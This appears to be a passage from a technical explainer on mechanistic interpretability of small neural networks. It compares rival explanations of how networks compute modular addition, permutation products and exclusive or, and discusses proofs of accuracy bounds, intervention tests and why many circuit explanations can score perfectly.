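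Zhong and colleagues had also seen the doubled frequencies, which they called "accompanying pizzas", and had written down the same product. They concluded that the circles at these frequencies had little effect on the final predictions, partly because those circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. They also found that, after they reduced the embedding to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, compared with 75% for the clock formula. These percentages are exact because they cover all 205,379 logits, but they describe a network altered by removing the accompanying circle.

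### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues then explained how the layer doubles an angle. They sorted the neurons by main frequency and looked at each neuron's phase, or how far its wave is shifted along the circle. A neuron with input phase φ responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a direction determined by φ. Its output weights also form a wave over the candidate answers, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Among neurons with the same main frequency, the input phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

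Leaving aside the length of the midpoint, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency, a neuron's contribution to the logit for c is

weight × ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

where ReLU is the usual name for replacing negative numbers with zero. This is the area of a rectangle, with the weight as its width and the rest as its height. Adding many rectangles side by side approximates the area under a curve, and here the exact area has a simple form:

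∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. The layer therefore performs numerical integration, and the area it approximates is the wave needed for the logits. No neuron multiplies a by b.

To test this reading, Yip and colleagues calculated the error between the sum of rectangles and the true area, as a fraction of the area's average size. They measured this error by running every input, and also proved an upper limit on it from the weights alone. The computation needed for the proof grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, rather than with the number of pairs times the size of the layer.

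| Key frequency | True relative error, every input | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 would be vacuous, because assuming that the area is always zero gives an error of 1. All four limits are below 1, so the integration account proves something about every input without running the network on any of them. But the limits are 11 to 16 times the true errors.

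The gap measures how much of the layer's accuracy the proof cannot account for. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the proof allows each rectangle to be wrong by up to twice the distance from its reference point. It then adds these errors as if they all had the same sign. In fact they partly cancel, because a rectangle that is too high on one side of its reference point is usually too low on the other. Crowded and sparse stretches of neurons also partly offset each other, but Yip and colleagues did not find an efficient way to calculate by how much.

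Some of the gap would remain even in an ideal network. The phases at frequency 12 are on average 0.054 radians apart, which implies about 116 neurons. If their phases were evenly spaced and their weights were equal, the true error would be almost zero, but the same proof would still give a limit of 0.1 to 0.2. The rest of the 0.70 comes from uneven spacing and weights, and from output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

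These limits apply to the absolute-value half of one layer. Unlike the bounds for the largest of four numbers, they do not bound accuracy. Yip and colleagues left a complete bound on the logits to future work.

### How many of 151 networks fit

Yip and colleagues trained the same design from 151 seeds. In 100 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons failed this check. The remaining 24 networks clearly do not fit this pattern.

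The rest of the account holds for fewer networks. Of the 100 networks that passed fully, 78 had closely doubled phases at every key frequency and 54 had phases spaced evenly enough to meet the team's criterion, so between 32 and 54 had both. The errors were still mostly small, with all true errors below 0.1 at 295 of the 358 key frequencies (82%) in these networks. The secondary frequency was twice the main one in about 84% of neurons.

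Each network's scores are exact, but the seeds are a sample of all possible training runs. If two-thirds of a sample of 151 networks pass, the 95% margin of error on that share is about ±7.5 percentage points.

### What a complete table is worth

Zhong and colleagues checked that the middle layer doubles angles by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues object that this treats the layer as a black box, because a list of its outputs is no simpler than the layer. They call such a list a "null interpretation" that provides no understanding of how the layer works.

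Listing the activations of the layer's 512 neurons on all 3,481 pairs would take about 1.8 million numbers, while the layer has about 131,000 weights. Like the lookup table for the largest of four numbers, this list would give a perfect match but a longer description.

Zhong and colleagues' explanation was a short formula, which they tested against the complete set of outputs. The formula compresses what the layer computes but doesn't explain why the weights compute it. The integration account explains why, and only that explanation makes it possible to prove anything without running the inputs.

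Yip and colleagues also relied on complete runs. A table of the results is a poor explanation of the network but a very good way to check one. The true errors of 0.03 to 0.05 came from a complete run, and without them nobody could tell whether a limit of 0.70 was high because the approximation was poor or because the proof was crude. The integral for the main frequency gives only the pizza formula, so it would not have revealed the secondary frequencies. Only a comparison with the network's actual logits showed that something was missing.

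### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same algorithm. It compares the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

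Since 59 is prime, it cannot be split in this way, but a frequency can still narrow down the answer. At frequency 12, adding 5 to a number moves it by only 1/59 of a turn. The numbers 23, 28, 33, 38 and 43 are therefore neighbours on the circle, and a neuron that responds to one also responds to the others. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, so a few frequencies together can single out one answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the counts in their trained networks closely matched this.

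They tested the account on networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs. They fitted simple waves to each neuron's input and replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add waves of a + b to the fit.

This is good evidence that the neurons compute waves, but little evidence of how they combine them. McCracken and colleagues prove that any neuron that computes such a wave responds to an approximate coset, so both the clock and pizza algorithms would pass the test. They accept this, and compare their algorithm to a general search method that programmers can implement in different ways. Their account and Yip and colleagues' account can both be true because they describe the computation at different levels of detail.

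Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the two designs also work alike inside. They took a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these inputs fitted the flat disc that midpoints form. They then found the pair of numbers that most activated each neuron in 703 trained networks. In both designs, these pairs were concentrated where a and b are equal, as expected if the neurons respond to a midpoint. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

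Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated both of Zhong and colleagues' measures exhaustively, with gradient symmetricity on all 59³ triples instead of 100. The two designs' scores still overlapped on both measures, so the small sample of triples did not cause the overlap. However, their own statistical test rated the difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong, and they found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks do receive a wave of a + b. This evidence fits the phrase "nearly the same", from one of their headings, better than their broader claim that the two designs are equivalent.

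How a network receives its inputs appears to matter more than whether it learns its attention. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed the two embeddings into a network side by side instead of adding them, the neurons no longer favoured equal inputs, and distance irrelevance was high. This may explain what Sager and colleagues found when they trained networks with side-by-side inputs to add modulo 31. Their networks scored 0.976 to 0.990 on distance irrelevance and showed no sign of the pizza algorithm under any training method that led to generalisation. In the two networks where they tested the fitted formula on its own, it was correct on every held-out pair.

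*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the role of the absolute value. The researchers trained a network on all 529 pairs modulo 23, then replaced its ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value but fell to 4.1%, about the same as guessing, with a purely linear function.

He and colleagues then analysed an idealised network that uses every frequency equally and squares its neurons' inputs. Its logits peak at a + b, but they also have false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The secondary frequencies in Yip and colleagues' network subtract waves that peak at exactly these two wrong answers, so the correction that makes a pizza look like a clock can be seen as removing them.

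All these accounts depend on each neuron having one main frequency after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this pattern in every neuron of a network trained on all pairs in a generalised version of the task. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that training does not guarantee it, although the counterexample network has only one neuron. A researcher studying a network with hundreds of neurons still has to check their frequencies before applying either formula.

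## Multiplying permutations: three explanations of the same networks

Three teams trained the same kind of network to multiply permutations and reached three different explanations of how it works. The task has only 14,400 inputs, so a shortage of data cannot account for the disagreement.

### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A row of five cards, A B C D E, has 120 permutations, and multiplying two of them means doing one after the other. Swapping the first two cards and then reversing the row turns A B C D E into E D C A B. Reversing first and then swapping gives D E C B A, so the order matters.

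Mathematicians call a collection like this a group. Any two members combine into another member, one member changes nothing, and every member has an opposite that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition, though the order in which you add them doesn't matter.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. The 24 permutations that keep the card in place 5 where it is form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row still keeps it there. If we follow each of these with a swap of places 1 and 5, we get the 24 permutations that move that card to place 1, which are a coset of the subgroup. The subgroup has five cosets, one for each place where the card can end up, and every permutation belongs to exactly one of them.

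A matrix representation replaces each permutation with a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. With three cards, swapping the outer two and then the first two turns A B C into B C A. In matrices, with the first step on the right, this is

```
0 1 0     0 0 1     0 1 0
1 0 0  ×  0 1 0  =  0 0 1
0 0 1     1 0 0     1 0 0
```

The same method gives 5 × 5 matrices for five cards. These matrices leave any column of five equal numbers unchanged, so one of the five dimensions carries no information. Removing it leaves the 4 × 4 "standard" representation, which cannot be broken down further. The group has seven such irreducible representations. One of the simplest is the "sign", a single number that is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

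### The network

The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to return the product xy, which means doing y and then x. It converts x and y into separate lists of numbers, which a single layer of 128 neurons combines. The logit for a candidate answer z is

logit(z) = bias(z) + Σ out(z) × ReLU(left(x) + right(y))

where the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, called left, right and out here. All three teams used training sets of 40% of the 14,400 pairs, or 5,760.

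### Explanation by matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the explanation of the modulo-113 network to other groups. The rotations in that network are equivalent to 2 × 2 matrices, and they proposed that networks also use matrices for permutations:

1. The left and right weights turn x and y into matrices.
2. The neurons multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix of xy.
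3. For each candidate z, the output weights combine this with the matrix that undoes z, and the logit is the trace of the result, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries.

The trace is largest for the permutation that changes nothing, which is the one left when z is correct. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that this algorithm is provably correct, while the claim that trained networks use it is an empirical finding.

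Chughtai and colleagues first compared the logits with the predicted traces on every pair of inputs. In their main network, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the other representations explained none. The same two representations accounted for nearly all of the left and right weights and about 94% of the output weights.

They then ran ablations. The network's normal loss was 2.38 × 10⁻⁶, and guessing evenly among 120 answers gives 4.79.

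| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000238 |
| Neurons replaced by the entries of the matrix of xy | 0.00000070 |
| Sign of xy removed from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Standard matrix of xy removed from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Only the unexplained part of the output weights kept | 4.80 |

These results fit the explanation well, but they provide little evidence about step 2. The matrix of xy accounts for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons tied to the standard representation. The separate matrices of x and y account for most of the rest, and 12.1% is unexplained. The ablations show that the network depends on the 11.3%, but not how the neurons could multiply two matrices.

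### Explanation by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except with the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They found that a neuron's left and right values were almost constant within cosets.

In their example, a neuron detects whether the product moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Its right value depends only on where y moves the card in place 5, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5. Its left value depends only on which card x moves to place 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the cards in places 1 to 5. The table gives the neuron's activation for each combination.

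| y moves the card in place 5 to | x brings it from place 1 | From place 2 | From place 3 | From place 4 | From place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The product moves the card from place 5 to place 1 only on the diagonal, where the two values cancel. Each cell covers 576 of the 14,400 pairs. The neuron is also silent above the diagonal, where the sums are negative, so when it is silent, the product belongs to the coset only a third of the time. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active above the diagonal, so both neurons are silent only on the diagonal.

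When the neuron is active, it lowers the logits of all answers in the coset relative to the others. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and every permutation belongs to five of them. With enough neurons, the correct answer is the only one whose logit no active neuron lowers in this way.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup (156 for five objects) for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's values. For over 99.2% of neurons, some subgroup reduced the variation, usually to almost nothing. Removing the neurons that matched no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

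They also altered the networks to test particular features of the circuit, and they could check the effects on every possible input. Reversing the sign of only the left or only the right values should stop the two from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both preserves the cancellation, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should turn every neuron into a complete detector, and the loss fell to almost zero. Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix explanation does not predict this last result.

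### Why the logits cannot decide between them

Stander and colleagues accepted that the logits resemble traces, but argued that counting cosets would produce the same resemblance. For the 25 cosets above, the match can be exact. Suppose each coset had a perfect detector that subtracts 1 from the logit of every answer in the coset whenever the correct answer is not in it. An answer that puts two of the five cards in the right place would lose 3 points. In general, an answer's logit would be the number of cards it puts in the right place minus 5.

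The trace of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix is the number of cards that stay in place. Undoing the candidate answer and then applying the correct one leaves a card in place exactly when the two answers agree about it. The matrix explanation therefore also predicts the number of agreements, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. If the detectors were perfect, comparing all 1,728,000 logits would not distinguish the two explanations, and doing so would require examining the weights and neurons.

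### Explanation by sets of vectors

Wu and colleagues looked at how the neurons fit together. The standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each place in the row, and the matrix of any permutation only shuffles them. With four objects instead of five, the vectors would point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron uses a pair of vectors from such a set, that the neurons together cover every possible pair, and that they all measure the vectors along the same direction.

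Measured along one direction, the five vectors become five numbers, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. Call them s₁ to s₅. The neuron for "place j to place i" then computes

ReLU(s at the place from which x brings a card to i − s at the place to which y moves the card in j)

Adding up all 25 neurons gives a simple result. Let w be the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x and y⁻¹ undoes y. If z is correct, w changes nothing. Apart from scale and a constant shared by all candidates,

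logit(z) = −Σ ReLU(s at the place to which w moves k − s at k)

with k running over the five places. Since w only reshuffles the five numbers, the five differences add up to zero. If any of them is not zero, at least one must be positive, and z loses points. As long as the five numbers all differ, the correct answer is the only one that loses nothing.

With the example numbers, the closest wrong answers swap two neighbouring values and score 2 points below the correct one. The formula depends on x, y and z only through w, so this gap is the same on all 14,400 pairs. The formula also explains why replacing ReLU with the absolute value improves the network. The linear halves of the neurons cancel in the sum, so the replacement doubles every logit.

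This explanation keeps much of the other two. Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's values come from a single irreducible representation and are constant on the cosets of a subgroup, those values must come from a set of vectors measured along one direction. Chughtai and colleagues had observed the first property, and Stander and colleagues the second. Neither group had worked out how the values of different neurons relate to one another.

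Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks from different seeds and expected them to learn the two representations with 4 × 4 matrices about equally often, but the standard one appeared far more often. The number of vectors each representation needs also explains this difference. The standard one needs at least five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 of the 128 available neurons.

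Later theory supports the claims about single neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation with the simple, aligned structure that Wu and colleagues observed. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs, that training covers every pair, and that the logits are still small. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the proof does not establish that the neurons share a direction or cover every pair of vectors.

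Researchers also still build on the matrix explanation. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) applies it to multiplication modulo certain numbers, which is not a group because some multiplications cannot be undone. The inputs divide into classes, and within each class, matrix-style features account for a substantial part of the network's logits.

### From an explanation to a checking program

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves an accuracy bound, as Gross and colleagues had done for the largest of four numbers. The program receives the network's weights and a description that assigns a representation and a pair of vectors to each neuron. It then takes four steps:

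1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on its margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each pair of inputs, find an upper bound on how much of this lead the differences between the real and idealised networks could remove.
4. Count the pairs on which the margin is larger.

Suppose the idealised network has a margin of 10. If the real network's correct logit is 1 lower on some pair, and its wrong logits differ from the idealised ones by at most 4, the margin shrinks by at most 5, so the real network still gives the right answer on that pair.

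The explanation lets the program run the idealised network only once in step 2, because that network has the same margin on every pair. Step 3 still covers all 14,400 pairs, but avoids calculating all 120 logits for each. Instead, the program works out the neurons' activations and multiplies overall sizes, such as the size of the error in the output weights by the size of the activations. The total computation grows with the square of the number of permutations, whereas the computation needed to run the network on every pair grows with the cube.

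A wrong description can't produce a false guarantee, because the program measures how far the real network is from whatever the description implies. The automatic method for finding descriptions was unreliable, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the description with the highest bound. That bound is valid because every attempt gives a valid bound, whereas picking the best of several scores based on a sample would risk overfitting. The running time excludes this search, as it does in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

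### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared their program with a full run over every input and with a program based on cosets.

| Method | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| Vector-set explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Vector-set explanation, 55 networks with no deviation found | 91.7% | not given |

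Hardly any network had a bound near the average of 50.4%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks and close to 0% for roughly half. The 45 networks in which Wu and colleagues found a deviation from their explanation must have had bounds of almost exactly 0%, because the other 55 averaged 91.7%, which is enough by itself to bring the overall average to 50.4%. Ten of those 55 had a bound below 95% even though inspection found nothing wrong.

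In one kind of deviation, the neurons do not all measure the vectors along the same direction. Different neurons use different values for s₁ to s₅ in the formula above, so the terms no longer combine into an expression that depends only on w. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights than the others, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training had found a poor solution. They do not fully understand how these networks work.

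In the other kind, some pairs of vectors have no neuron. The sum is therefore incomplete, so the argument that the margin is the same on every input fails again. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modulo-59 network approximates an area with rectangles.

Measuring accuracy would not have revealed either deviation, because accuracy averaged 100% across the full run, including the deviating networks. Wu and colleagues first learned that they did not understand these networks when the proofs failed. Because they identified the deviations by examining failures, the 91.7% is not an independent test of the explanation on the remaining networks.

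The explanation fits some other groups less well. Wu and colleagues found deviations in 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects, and in 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. The method still gave useful accuracy bounds for some networks trained on each group.

They could not get meaningful bounds on the loss for any of these tasks. A positive lead is enough to prove that an answer is correct, but it proves little about confidence. If the program guarantees a lead of 5 points, all 119 wrong answers might trail by exactly 5, and the loss could be as high as

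ln(1 + 119 × e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.59

### An intervention test that a wrong explanation passes

Wu and colleagues also checked how much Stander and colleagues' interventions could reveal by repeating them on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and zero on its own, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks. The interventions in the last three rows add random noise to the neurons, with the average shown and a standard deviation of 1.

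| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Loss, permutations | Accuracy, modulo 53 | Loss, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.00000197 | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
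| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with average 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Noise with average 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise with average −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The modulo-53 networks had a higher loss before any intervention because they had less training, but each intervention changed the results in the same direction. If these results confirmed the coset explanation, they would also confirm it for networks without usable cosets.

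The sizes of the reported losses for permutations should be treated with some caution. By the ln 2 argument used for the modulo-113 network, an accuracy of 88% implies an average loss of at least 0.08. The reported loss is 0.029, so the accuracy and loss columns cannot be plain averages over the same inputs and networks. This discrepancy does not affect the directions of the changes.

The interventions test features that several algorithms share. Exchanging the embeddings harms any network that stores its two inputs differently, and in the permutation task the order of the inputs matters anyway. Reversing one sign harms any network that has to compare the left and right values. Stander and colleagues considered the gain from the absolute value evidence for cosets, but it also appears in networks that use waves to add numbers.

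More inputs would not have helped. They would only have reduced sampling error, and the results from 128 networks already left no doubt that accuracy fell to 0%. The test needed a prediction that would fail if the network used some other method. The explanation correctly predicted the drop, but rival explanations predicted it too. Causal scrubbing can also pass a false explanation when its score is exact, but in that case the errors happened to cancel in the average.

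This does not refute the coset explanation of the permutation networks. Wu and colleagues found coset structure in every network they examined, and their own explanation implies it. Stander and colleagues also removed neurons that matched no subgroup, which is a more specific test of cosets than the interventions in the table. The result supports the claim that the networks compute their answers with coset neurons, but it does not show how those neurons combine to single out one answer.

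### How much a failed proof counts

The coset program scored 0% on all 100 networks, but a vacuous bound is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation is true of these neurons but incomplete. It leaves out the bias and the exact left and right values, and its only requirement for the output weights is that they be lower inside the coset. Someone writing a proof has to fill these gaps with assumptions, and the bound depends on which ones they choose.

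Wu and colleagues averaged each neuron's left and right values over its cosets and made worst-case assumptions about what remained. The idealised network had a positive margin, but the real network could differ from it by far more than that margin. They retrained the networks without a bias so that omitting it would not count against the explanation, but the bound was still 0%. They proved that the coset explanation would guarantee perfect accuracy under several additional conditions, but the real networks did not closely meet them. They accept that some worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, so a better program might still get a useful bound from cosets.

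*Interactions between crosscoder features* says these results and those for modular addition show that more detailed explanations give better bounds. The comparison between cosets and vector sets is consistent with this, but the same people wrote both programs and based one on their own explanation, which may have biased the comparison. A high bound is less open to this doubt, because a bound of 95% guarantees correct answers on at least 13,680 of the 14,400 pairs, whoever wrote the program. It counts in favour of the explanation because the program reached it in about a third of the time needed to run the network on every pair.

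## Exclusive or: many explanations with perfect scores

Three teams produced the three explanations of the permutation networks, and nobody knows how many others would have fitted equally well. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation. They chose exclusive or, which has four possible inputs and needs only a handful of neurons, so they could list the candidate explanations as well as run every input. In their main example, more than 45,000 explanations had perfect scores.

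### Searching from both ends

The network in this example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it for explanations using the two approaches researchers usually take. In the first, they find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. In the second, they start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry out its steps.

They scored circuits by circuit error:

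circuit error = share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network give different answers

With four inputs, the error can only be 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A network of this shape with one output has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some connections and remove the rest. Many of these leave no path from the inputs to the output.

A circuit with zero error still needs an interpretation. For this task, interpreting a circuit means reading each neuron's activation as a binary digit and naming a logic gate that produces it. Often more than one reading is possible. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b) outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes "or" if every activation above ½ counts as a 1, but "and" if the cut-off is 1½.

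The gates must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is the first neuron minus twice the second. Reading the neurons as "or" and "and" is consistent, because exclusive or means "or, but not and". Reading both as "and" is inconsistent, because the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would then give the same digits, but exclusive or has different outputs for them.

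### Interchange intervention accuracy

A researcher who starts from an algorithm needs a different score, based on interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but sets one internal value to what it was on a second input, the source. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree.

interchange intervention accuracy = share of (base, source) pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap

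Exclusive or has 16 such pairs. One example network has two neurons, p = ReLU(a − b) and q = ReLU(b − a), and outputs 1 if p + q is above ½. In the proposed algorithm, p means "only the first digit is 1", q means "only the second digit is 1", and the output is "p or q". The table shows p + q when p comes from the source and q from the base.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
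|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm predicts the network's output in all 16 cells, so its accuracy is 100%. A second algorithm, which returns 1 if exactly one of p and q is 1, always agrees with the first on ordinary inputs, because p and q are never both 1. The two differ only when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), where the second algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. The second algorithm therefore scores 15/16, or 93.75%. Ten pairs drawn at random would miss that cell 52% of the time, so running every pair is useful even for a task this small.

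### How many explanations tie

Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues found 85 with zero error. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

They started from two hand-picked algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 minimal mappings (ones with no unnecessary neurons) with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They tried only two algorithms, so the smaller total is not evidence that this criterion is stricter.

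A second network, described in the appendix, gives a better idea of how strict a test interchange interventions are. That network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, or about 1,900 per circuit. Interchange interventions ruled out 52 of the 56 candidate formulas, but the other four all aligned perfectly with the network.

The number of explanations grew steeply with the size of the network, as does the number of candidates. With five neurons in each hidden layer instead of three, the network has 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion possible subsets of them. Méloux and colleagues also trained networks on several logic tasks at once, and varied the noise in training, the loss at which training stopped and the mix of training inputs. They found competing explanations under these conditions too, and in a check on a network that classifies handwritten digits.

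The scores for exclusive or have no sampling error, so the 85 circuits tie because of the criterion. Circuit error depends only on the answers to ordinary inputs, and all 85 give the same answers.

### Breaking a tie with another test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an even smaller example to show what can break such a tie. The input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B", so either part alone is enough. The table counts how often each circuit matches the full network, first on the two ordinary inputs and then with A or B set to 0 or 1. Parts outside the circuit stay at 0 throughout.

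| Parts in the circuit | Matches on ordinary inputs | Matches after setting A or B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 2 | 2 of 8 |
| A | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| A and B | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 |

Three circuits tie on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit, as researchers often do, leaves A and B tied and discards the only circuit that describes the whole network correctly. Setting one part of the network at a time breaks the tie and leaves only one circuit with the top score.

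### Whether the explanations conflict

Explanations can differ without contradicting each other. In the example above, "A is enough to produce the output" and "B is enough" are both true. They conflict only if each is taken as the whole mechanism. Some of the 85 circuits may be related in this way, or may differ only by a connection that does nothing.

Two interpretations can also differ only in labeling. Swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 at a neuron, and adjusting the gates to match, gives an equivalent interpretation. Six hidden neurons allow at most 2⁶ = 64 such versions of one interpretation, so even if Méloux and colleagues counted all of them separately, more than eight distinct interpretations per circuit would remain on average. These differ in what they say the neurons compute, because they assign different logical functions to the same neurons.

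Later studies of language models disagree about how much the differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs used to search for circuits in Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits it found had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that its competing circuits were not interchangeable. A researcher with several high-scoring circuits therefore has to test whether they behave alike rather than assume it from the scores.

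### Whether four inputs are too few

Four yes-or-no answers can form only 16 patterns, so ties are unavoidable among 262,144 ways to choose connections. A fair objection is that exclusive or makes ties unusually easy to get.

More inputs make ties harder to achieve, but counting alone cannot rule them out. The modulo-113 network has 113^12,769 possible lists of answers, or about 2^87,000. It has more than 120,000 weights into and out of its neurons, so there are over 2^120,000 ways to keep some and delete the rest. A huge number of these circuits must therefore give the same answers as each other on every pair, although counting does not show that any of them give the correct answers.

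*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a related idea to prove that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a model that some of them produce nearly the same output. For example, thirty parts that each add between 0 and 1 to a logit form over a billion subsets, with totals between 0 and 30. On average, about 3,600 of these totals fall in each interval of 0.0001. Differences that small don't change the model's answer if the correct answer has a clear lead.

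Trained language models also provide direct evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, where the answer is Simba. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the first-step answer.

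Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of chosen neurons, but used only one wording of each question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer on its own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was more sure, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Changing an answer is easier than reproducing a network's behaviour, so these subsets, unlike the 85 circuits, are not complete explanations.

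### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave this question open and describe several responses. A pragmatic researcher could accept any explanation that helps people predict and control the network, even if many others do too. If understanding requires a single explanation, researchers need stricter criteria. One candidate is length, which counted against the lookup table for the largest of four numbers, but A and B in the example above would still be tied. Méloux and colleagues also point to inner interpretability, a framework for judging an explanation by several criteria together.

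The pragmatic standard requires more than accurate prediction. In the network with two copies of X, the explanation that mentions only A predicts every ordinary output, but someone who relied on it to switch the output off would silence A and find that nothing changed. Explanations that predict equally well can therefore differ in how useful they are for controlling the network, and only interventions show which ones fail.

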